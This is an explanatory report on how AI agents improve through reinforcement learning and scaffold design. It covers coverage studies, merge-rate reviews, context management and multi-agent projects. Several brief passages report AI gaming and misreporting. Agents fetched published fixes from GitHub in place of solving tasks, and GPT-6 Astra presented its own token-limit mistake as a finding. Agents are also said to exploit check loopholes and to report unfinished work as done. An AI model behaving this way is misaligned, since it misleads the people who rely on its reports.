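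If RL compute kept growing as fast as it did between o1 and o3, a 27-fold increase would take less than two generations of models. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using that much for RL, and he expected one or two more cheap jumps in reasoning ability.

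RL compute started small and grew very fast, but it is harder to show that this growth caused the improvement. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of gains to RL and other later training alone. If that is right, a new base model cannot explain the gains. Longer reasoning still could, since it was introduced in the same models. The small starting amount also explains only why developers could increase RL compute tenfold so many times, not why each increase helped as much as it did.

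Gains can continue after RL compute exceeds pretraining compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Composer 1.5, a coding agent, received 20 times more RL than Composer 1, on the same pretrained model. This training used more compute than pretraining the base model, and scores on Cursor's internal coding benchmark kept rising, especially on difficult tasks. The result is consistent with Ord, who predicts that further gains will become expensive but does not predict that they will stop.

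### The slowdown that some expected in 2026

The small-base argument implies that agents should improve more slowly once RL takes up a large share of training compute, because developers can then no longer multiply RL compute by ten without multiplying their budgets too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, made this prediction after METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) confirmed that growth had sped up. The essay estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Its best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to the old doubling time of seven months in 2027. It noted that better scaffolds and AI that speeds up research, among other things, could make the forecast wrong.

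By November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's main measure. That month's update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, almost the same as at the start of the year. The second half of the forecast concerns 2027 and is still unresolved.

Other measures are less clear. In a discussion of the essay, readers noticed that horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their earlier, slower growth after o3, while horizons at 50% had not. Naam also found slower growth in OpenAI's internal horizon, though it covers a different mix of work.

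The absence of a slowdown is evidence against the simplest version of the small-base argument, in which cheap increases in RL compute were almost the only source of fast growth. It is weaker evidence on whether RL itself has become more expensive to scale, because developers may have found better RL methods or environments, raised their total budgets, or gained more from pretraining, where SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed earlier problems. Outsiders would need to know how much RL compute each new model used to distinguish these explanations, and leading developers rarely publish that.

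## Testing whether the training taught new abilities and whether they transfer

When a model's score rises during RL, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may just have become more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. The difference matters for forecasts because if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, pretraining limits how far it can go. It also matters whether the gains carry over to other work. Most jobs have no automatic check, so a model that improves only at checkable tasks would be much less useful than you would expect from its benchmark scores.

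### The Pass@N test

Researchers usually test for new abilities by giving the base model and the RL-trained model the same problems and the same large number of attempts. They then compare the models' Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, which is also called coverage when N is large. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained one, RL probably made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model solves problems that the base model never does, it may have learned something new.

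Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of solving the problem at least once, and in 1,024 attempts it is almost certain to. If RL then raises the success rate on a single attempt (Pass@1) to 60%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts (Pass@1024) hardly changes.

RL can also raise Pass@1 while lowering coverage. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have 80 ordinary problems and 20 unusual ones. Before RL, the model solves each ordinary problem 40% of the time and each unusual one 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the ordinary ones 90% of the time and never solves the unusual ones.

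| Attempts per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 72% |
| 4 | 71% | 80% |
| 16 | 86% | 80% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 80% |

The trained model is much better for a user who makes one attempt, but the base model is better for someone who can make 16 attempts and recognise a correct answer.

### What Pass@N cannot show

A model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve the problem. With a success rate of 0.1%, it would fail 1,024 times in a row 36% of the time. Researchers can only say that success is very rare, and more attempts might reverse a conclusion that the model can't solve the problem.

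A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. Answers in the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (cited by Cheng and colleagues) found that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change which model appears to have wider coverage. Guessing is less of a problem in programming, where a random program almost never passes the tests.

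For agents, greater reliability is hard to distinguish from a new ability. Suppose a task has 40 steps, every step must succeed, and the base model gets each step right 70% of the time. It would complete the task less than once in a million attempts, and its Pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, would be below 0.1%. If RL raised the success rate per step to 99%, the model would complete the whole task 67% of the time. Measured by Pass@1024, this would look like a new ability. The base model could already do every step, but no user could have got it to finish the task, so in practice the ability is new.

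### Why studies of coverage disagree

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. This suggests that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL training widened that range.

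Cheng and colleagues found both effects in one set of experiments. They compared three models' results before and after RL, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Two were the Qwen3-14B models from their scaling-law tests, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. The third was Google's Gemma-3-12B, which they trained on the same mathematics problems.

The most common result, especially in mathematics, was higher Pass@1 and lower Pass@1024, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, the Qwen model trained only on mathematics raised its Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Before training, the model had failed all 1,024 attempts at about two-thirds of the puzzles.

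Coverage thus tended to widen when the base model could solve few of the problems even with many attempts, as Liu and colleagues also observed. There was little room for RL to widen coverage when the base model already solved most problems in some attempts, and training could make rare solutions disappear. Cheng and colleagues' main runs lasted only 200 steps, so coverage can widen without prolonged training.

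The starting level does not fully explain the results. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the two Qwen models' scores moved in opposite directions, although the models differed only in whether their training included code. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems. That comparison deserves less weight, because the AIME has so few questions that one or two can noticeably change the score.

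Pass@1 is also a poor guide to coverage. On BoxNet, Gemma's coverage widened while its Pass@1 fell.

### How RL changes a model's strategies

Cheng and colleagues compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions from six benchmarks before and after RL on mathematics. Each version answered every question 16 times. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped answers that relied on the same main idea. For example, trying every possibility and deriving the answer algebraically counted as different strategies, but a change of notation did not count as a new strategy.

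After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. The 95% interval for the decrease runs from 0.38 to 0.78. One coding task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. The base model used three strategies across its 16 answers, but after RL all 16 answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range in which the answer could lie.

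But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers, or 12.7%, used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another coding question, which asks for places where two patterns occur close together, the base model always compared the positions pair by pair. After RL, 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search instead.

This is weak evidence that RL taught the model new strategies. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, a batch of 16 answers has a 44% chance of not including it. At 1%, the chance is 85%. A second batch of 16 base-model answers would also contain some strategies that the first batch lacked. The base model already used binary search on one of the two questions, so RL did not teach it the technique from scratch. The trained model used binary search on both, so RL may have taught it to use the technique in more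 places.

Cheng and colleagues explain these changes with a simple mathematical model. The language model first picks a strategy *z* for a problem *x*, then writes an answer *y* using that strategy:

P(*z*, *y* | *x*) = P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

RL makes the model more likely to use strategies that worked in training. The more similarly the model represents a new problem to the training problems, the more this effect carries over. If training continues long enough, the model uses only the strategies that training reinforces most for that kind of problem. If several strategies are tied, their relative probabilities stay the same as before training.

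Suppose that on a new problem the base model picks strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Only one strategy works, and the model always carries it out correctly. The table gives the success rate after two different sets of training problems.

| Strategy that works | Before RL | After training that favours A and B | After training that favours B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 67% | 0% |
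| B | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 25% |

Each remaining strategy's share is its original share divided by the remaining strategies' combined original share. If training keeps only B and C, B's share becomes 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. Training can therefore make the same base model better or worse at a problem, depending on the training data. If C is the strategy that works and training has eliminated it, the trained model would never find the solution, although the base model would find it within a few dozen attempts.

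RL can also increase coverage without teaching the model a new strategy. If a model uses a rare, correct strategy in 0.05% of attempts and RL raises that to 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts rises from 40% to 99%. An increase in Pass@1024 like the one on BoxNet therefore does not prove that the model learned a new way to solve the puzzles.

The mathematical model assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, so it can't be used to determine whether RL ever creates new ones. In the model, changing how often each strategy is used is enough to produce both the narrowing and the widening that researchers have observed.

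### Multi-step tool use

There is less evidence on coverage for agents, partly because a thousand attempts at a long task cost far more than a thousand answers to a mathematics problem. Surge AI, which sells training environments, trained the 122-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-122B on office-style tasks. The agent had to use spreadsheets, calendars, a browser and a file system, usually for 25 to 40 turns or more. The company measured success with one attempt and with four.

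The base model was too weak for RL with a pass-or-fail reward. Given four attempts per task, it earned a reward on only 16.8% of training tasks, and a smaller model did so on only 2.4%. Surge AI therefore trained the model on demonstrations first, then used RL with partial credit. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with some reward to 82.7%.

Pass@1 rose from 0% to 16.5% on the office tasks in Toolathlon, a public benchmark that the company had not trained on. Four attempts are too few to tell whether this is a new ability, because a base model with a 1% success rate would fail all four 96% of the time. Training on demonstrations may also have taught the model things that RL alone would not.

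The agents' records show that the base model and the version trained only on demonstrations often read the right files and then stopped before writing the result. In one task, the agent had to compare four library reports with a catalogue and save a list of books to add or delete. Both earlier versions gathered the correct evidence but never produced the file. After RL, the model recovered from opening the wrong sheet, wrote the list and checked it. It had apparently learned to finish work it could already do most of, which fits the 40-step example above.

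RL also led the model to make several independent tool calls in one turn, such as reading several stored notes at once. Surge AI did not see this in either earlier version and had not rewarded it directly. This shows that RL can change how an agent organises its work as well as how often it gets a step right, though it does not prove that the base model could never make several calls in one turn.

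### Transfer to other checkable tasks

A model can improve by learning quirks of its training environment, such as the format of a tool's output or a weakness in the checker. Testing it on new tasks from the same environment would not reveal this, so Surge AI also tested its model on three outside benchmarks of tool use.

| Test | Gain in Pass@1, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| New tasks from the training environment | +17.3 |
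| Toolathlon | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | +3.5 |

Some of the gain carried over to all three, but it was largest on the tasks most like those in training. The benchmarks differ in scale and difficulty, so these figures do not measure the fraction of the gain that transferred. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that its environments teach general abilities. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiment, which used RL without demonstrations, success on the harder test more than tripled, even though that test includes apps absent from training. The agent was still writing Python to control simulated apps, so this shows transfer to new apps within a familiar kind of task.

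Transfer between subjects is less predictable. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on many other tasks it improved one model's performance and worsened the other's. Such a decline on one task after training on another is called forgetting. Adding coding problems to the training improved coding, but not every other ability.

RL seems to cause less forgetting than training on demonstrations, at least in these experiments. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. The smaller Qwen model also forgot a good deal, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and scored higher than the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

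Their explanation is that RL can reinforce any successful strategy the model comes up with, while imitation reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations. Imitation should therefore do less harm when the teacher already solves problems much as the student does. The results fit this explanation, since the teacher, Qwen3-32B, is closely related to the Qwen student and not to Gemma, but two models are a small test of the idea.

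Frontier models show a hint of the same limited transfer. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures of progress but not in WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this setup. However, there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a speed-up.

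### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even in programming, an automatic check covers only part of what people want. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent's code succeeds if it passes the tests. A software project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features working.

In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from September 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

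Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style, but others did not fix the original problem or broke other parts of the project.

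METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises the work. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, the maintainers made approval easier by ignoring the usual requirement to include new tests.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores.

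From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely moved, but many code changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. In this case, progress on the automatic check came before progress on what the maintainers wanted. This order alone does not show that one led to the other, because Anthropic may have trained the later model on code quality directly.

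### Tasks that call for judgement

Some research tasks have no tests to pass. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's update on AI abilities. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

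Recent models showed signs of improvement at designing evaluations. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Clearing that bar presumably takes less skill than being useful to METR's researchers. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Each result depends on experts' time and opinions, so researchers cannot collect hundreds of scores as easily as they can for code.

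*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, gives a more precise comparison. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly about their ratings, and tests whether a model prefers the proposal they rated higher.

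Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random choice. With 92 pairs, the standard error of the model's score is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was probably better than chance and very probably worse than the other researchers. But the benchmark counts any disagreement with the researchers as an error, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research.

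### Real office work

In an October 2026 trial, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks included designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, so the 65% is not the share of tasks completed. It also doesn't show that the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements.

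The AI agents did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic test of the code would not catch this mistake, because the code can run without errors. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

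*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later trial in November that tested six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. None met the employee standard, even though those two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's trials can understate progress because the organisation removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that work. An average over the remaining tasks does not include this improvement.

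The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models account for only part of the increase from 2.5%.

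### Does training on checkable tasks improve judgement?

One explanation for these results is that RL on checkable tasks teaches little that helps with judgement. A model learns to pass tests, but the reward doesn't train the separate ability to decide which experiment is worth running. The Epoch AI study supports this concern, since it includes the caveat that the speed-up it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check.

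Another possibility is that the abilities do carry over, but later and more weakly. RL on checkable tasks can make a model better at checking its own work, recovering from mistakes and finishing what it starts, all of which are useful in almost any job. But a person may reject a result because of a single serious flaw, so the benefit could stay hidden until the model is good at everything the job requires.

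A calculation shows how long this delay could be. If a result must meet ten requirements, and the model independently meets each one 65% of the time, only about 1% of its results are acceptable. If it meets each one 90% of the time, 35% are acceptable. Most of the improvement from 65% to 90% could therefore happen while people were still rejecting almost everything. In real work, the model may improve much more slowly on the hardest requirements than on the easy ones, which would make the delay longer.

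The improvements in evaluation design and freelance work are evidence that judgement is still improving. They are weaker evidence that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because pretraining and scaffolds also improved, and some developers, including DeepSeek, now train directly on tasks that have no simple check.

A more direct test would be to train one model with RL only on mathematics and code, then have people compare its research plans from before and after without knowing which are which. Cheng and colleagues came close to this design by comparing models before and after RL, but they used standard benchmarks instead of expert judgement. Their results suggest that the answer could depend on the base model. For now, a delayed and weaker benefit seems more plausible than none, since habits such as finishing a task are useful well beyond code. But a developer who needs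 better judgement has little reason to expect that training on more coding tasks will provide it.

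## Building the scaffold around a model

Changing the scaffold is the only way to improve an agent without more training. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts safety controls and the software that coordinates several agents as part of the scaffold, along with the loop and the tools.

### The loop and its stopping rule

The loop turns a model's separate replies into a series of actions. According to *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), the model in many coding agents proposes each action, and the scaffold determines whether to run it and what to keep in the record. *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes others in which the scaffold takes the model through fixed phases and controls when each one ends. Fixed phases can keep a weak model on task, but they make it harder to return to an earlier phase when a test shows that the model misunderstood the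 problem.

A scaffold also needs a rule for ending the run. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds for very small models. In three of them (pi, OpenCode and goose), the model alone determines when the work is finished. A fourth, Mingbird, adds automatic checks. All five also have a time limit.

Letting the model decide when to stop adds little overhead, but the model may stop too early. Recent models still do this, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for turns that end before the work is done. An agent can also keep working without making progress. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that different scaffolds tend to fail in different ways, including idle loops and runs that use up all their turns.

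Small details of the loop can matter a lot. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 445 software tasks in three scaffolds. It scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The lower score was associated with replies that hit the maximum length, which OpenCode does not ask the model to continue.

### Tools

Tools let the model act on files and programs, and scaffolds differ in how many they offer. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent has only a command shell, while Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

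The scaffold sends a description of every tool with each request, so each added tool makes every request longer. If the instructions and tool descriptions total 10,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends a million tokens of instructions and descriptions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so this text adds $8 to the cost of the run, before any discount for repeated text.

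Extra tools may not be worth this cost. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which Fan and colleagues varied the tools, planning and context management inside one lightweight scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, capable models did as well with only a shell as with more tools, and the shell-only runs cost less.

A tool can also let the agent complete the task without solving it. Agents in Liu and Han's early runs had web access, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

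### Prompts and written skills

Pretraining teaches a model a lot about programming, but not, for example, a particular company's rules for releasing software. The scaffold can supply such knowledge in the prompt. It can also offer skills, which are documents with guidance on one type of task. Writing a page of instructions takes much less work than training a model, but the instructions take up space in the model's context and help only if the model can act on them.

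Epoch AI used a benchmark called EBR-bench to test how much written advice helps. A model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, and can complete up to 21 objectives in each playthrough. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that a guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. The models still scored far below the expert's 20. A later guide with specific step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

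Instructions can also become outdated when the model changes. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 has a section on instructions written for earlier models. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) tested this in security work, using scaffolds that software had adapted to particular models. The scaffold built for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's success rate by 32.2 percentage points, but the one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2 points.

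### Managing a full context window

Long runs get expensive because every request contains the whole record so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 5 million tokens over 100 steps and 20 million over 200. Longer inputs can also make a model less accurate. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) studied this effect in *Context Rot* and think it may be stronger in real applications than in their tests.

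To save space, the scaffold can summarise the record, delete old tool results, or move information into files that the model can consult later. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested several such methods and found that they can improve performance substantially, although some models use them better than others.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the control version, the record grew until it filled the window, and the run then stopped even if the repair was incomplete. The other version made three changes:

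- It shortened old tool results once the prompt reached half the window. The newest four stayed complete. Older ones kept only their beginning and end, and the length limit halved as their age doubled.
- It watched for stalled work, such as a command that kept failing in the same way or repeated reading without an edit. It then told the model to try something else.
- It prevented a few predictable command problems, such as setup output long enough to fill the context.

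None of this required extra calls to the model. In one run, the scaffold detected at turn 32 that the model was repeating itself and told it to change its approach. After turn 60 it began shortening old results, cutting one from 26,684 characters to 512. The scaffold kept the full text in its record.

| Context window (tokens) | Solved by the control | Solved with the changes | Solved only with the changes | Solved only by the control |
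|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 |

With the smallest window, the changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. This is unlikely to be chance, since 34 tasks were completely solved only with the changes and just five only without them. The gain at 43,008 tokens is less certain, and there was no gain at 262,144.

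The most likely reason is that the changes mainly solve a shortage of space. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit, so the control had room to finish. The larger window alone raised the control's result from 43 to 102. At 20,480 tokens, the changes recovered 29 of the 59 solutions that were lost with the small window. Lewis ran the three window sizes at different times, with some other changes in between, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a row.

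The gain required more computation. At 20,480 tokens, the number of turns rose from 3,280 to 6,517, and the input rose from 37.8 million to 80.7 million tokens, or from 0.88 million to 1.12 million per solved task. Much of the increase occurred because the control had already run out of space.

Lewis tested the three changes only as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The control was also weak because it had no way to continue once the context window was full. A scaffold that already uses compaction would presumably gain less. Three other models also produced more solutions with the package at the smallest window: Devstral went from 22 to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25, although Nemotron's gain could be due to chance.

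Even with larger context windows, developers must choose when to shorten, or compact, the record. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives results for five models with compaction either at 250,000 tokens or at about 90% of the full window. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. The other three scored less than 5 points better. A developer who tested only one setting could easily have misjudged GPT-5.5 or Fable 5.

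### Memory between sessions

A model's weights stay fixed, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the scaffold gives it the information again, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains. This memory can be a folder of ordinary files, as in Anthropic's scaffold for long coding projects, which *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes. In the first session, the model prepares the environment and a list of features to build. In each later session, it makes a small change, tests it, and leaves progress notes and a saved version of the code for the next session.

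Writing and rereading notes uses tokens, and a mistaken note can mislead every later session. EBR-bench tests whether the benefits of notes outweigh these drawbacks. A model normally plays ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count, so it can use the first eight to learn. It can carry specific lessons forward only through its notes and the summaries from compaction.

When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2026, three leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. They tried few of the available strategies and kept making the same tactical mistakes. An outside audit found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes an ability worth testing.

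Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after all its playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models completed two to three more. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

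The comparison with people is approximate. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI measured a person's learning as the difference between their first two playthroughs and their scored ones. People knew the first two did not count, which may have made their improvement look larger.

A high score also does not always reflect broad learning. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy the benchmark is supposed to test.

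Epoch AI adjusted the prompt and the compaction settings during these months, but the agents had a notes folder throughout. The folder was nearly useless to the July models but valuable to those released a few months later, so most of the improvement in learning probably came from the models.

### Checking and retrying

A scaffold can catch work that the model wrongly reports as finished by running tests, a compiler or a proof checker, then returning any errors so the model can try again. *ForgeTrain*, which has agents build software for training AI models, divides the project into milestones with automatic checks. The agents must reproduce reference results exactly before they work on making the software faster.

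Every check takes time, and every new attempt uses more tokens. Retrying is pointless if the model repeats the same action, so Lewis's scaffold prompted the model to change its approach. As in training, an agent can exploit loopholes in the checks, and some work has no suitable check.

### Choosing among several attempts

Because a model may fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, a scaffold can run several attempts and choose one. For numerical answers, it can choose the most common result, as OpenAI did in tests of o1. For code, it can run tests or have a model compare the candidates.

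Liu and Han's repeated runs give an idea of how much choosing between attempts could help. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-benchVerified, running the same agent again typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. A single attempt succeeds on about half of those 13%, so a perfect selector with two attempts to choose from would raise the pass rate by about 6.5 points, at twice the cost. Choosing at random would add nothing, and a real selector would fall somewhere in between.

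An agent that makes separate attempts at a task also can't use what it learned in one attempt during another. This matters more when the agent has more time, because it could have used that time to build on earlier work.

### What long runs add

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks and gives an agent at least 12 hours for each. The tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts averaged 57 hours per task. The agent can run its own tests at any time and can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases or criteria and returns feedback such as a score or a diagnosis.

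Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. Of that 12.3-point gain, 6.7 points came between the second and fourth hours and only 0.4 in the last two. The scores record the best result up to each point, so they can rise through luck as well as learning.

To separate the two, the ByteDance researchers tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with a total of 12 hours. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six fresh attempts of two hours each, and the researchers kept the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the six attempts scored 36.1.

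This is good evidence that accumulated work can help an agent more than extra attempts. It does not show whether the benefit came from the model's context or from the files it had built up. Some tasks may also take longer than two hours, which would put the short attempts at a disadvantage even if the agent learned nothing from feedback.

Context length still mattered on these tasks. On 42 of them, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with limits of 200,000 and 1 million tokens before compaction. The larger limit added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though the agent could keep files in both cases. In Lewis's experiment, 262,144 tokens were enough because the tasks were much shorter.

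Much of an agent's work in a long run does not improve its results. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to recreate the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. Only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score, but together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The agent kept a working version and repaired one part at a time, so a failed experiment did not undo its earlier progress.

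Newer agents improve their scores faster during a run. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). The researchers estimate that this gain doubles roughly every three months. They ran the GPT models in Codex and the others in Claude Code, so the trend reflects models and their scaffolds together.

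### Several agents in parallel

A single agent has one context window and usually does one thing at a time. A scaffold can run many agents at once, each with its own window, and give them a shared place to store their results. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost $20,000 in total, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel.

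Adding agents helps only with work they can divide. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, 16 agents can finish it at most 6.4 times faster than one, and 1,000 agents at most 9.9 times faster. Coordination reduces the benefit further. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. The team reports that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work, as they do in large software projects.

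Formal mathematics is easier to divide among agents. Once they agree on the exact statement of an intermediate theorem, one can prove it while another uses it, and a proof checker catches invalid proofs. In August 2026, a team at Anthropic used this approach for Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians had already proved it, but nobody had written the complete proof in a form a computer could check.

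Dozens of Claude agents finished the job in 11 days. According to Anthropic, they proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines for the proof checker Lean. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. The scaffold was based on Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. According to DAPLab (2026), Prove2Me keeps all statements in a single tree, tracks which theorems depend on which, and divides the project into missions that agents can work on in parallel. The agents also checked one another's statements. This matters because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

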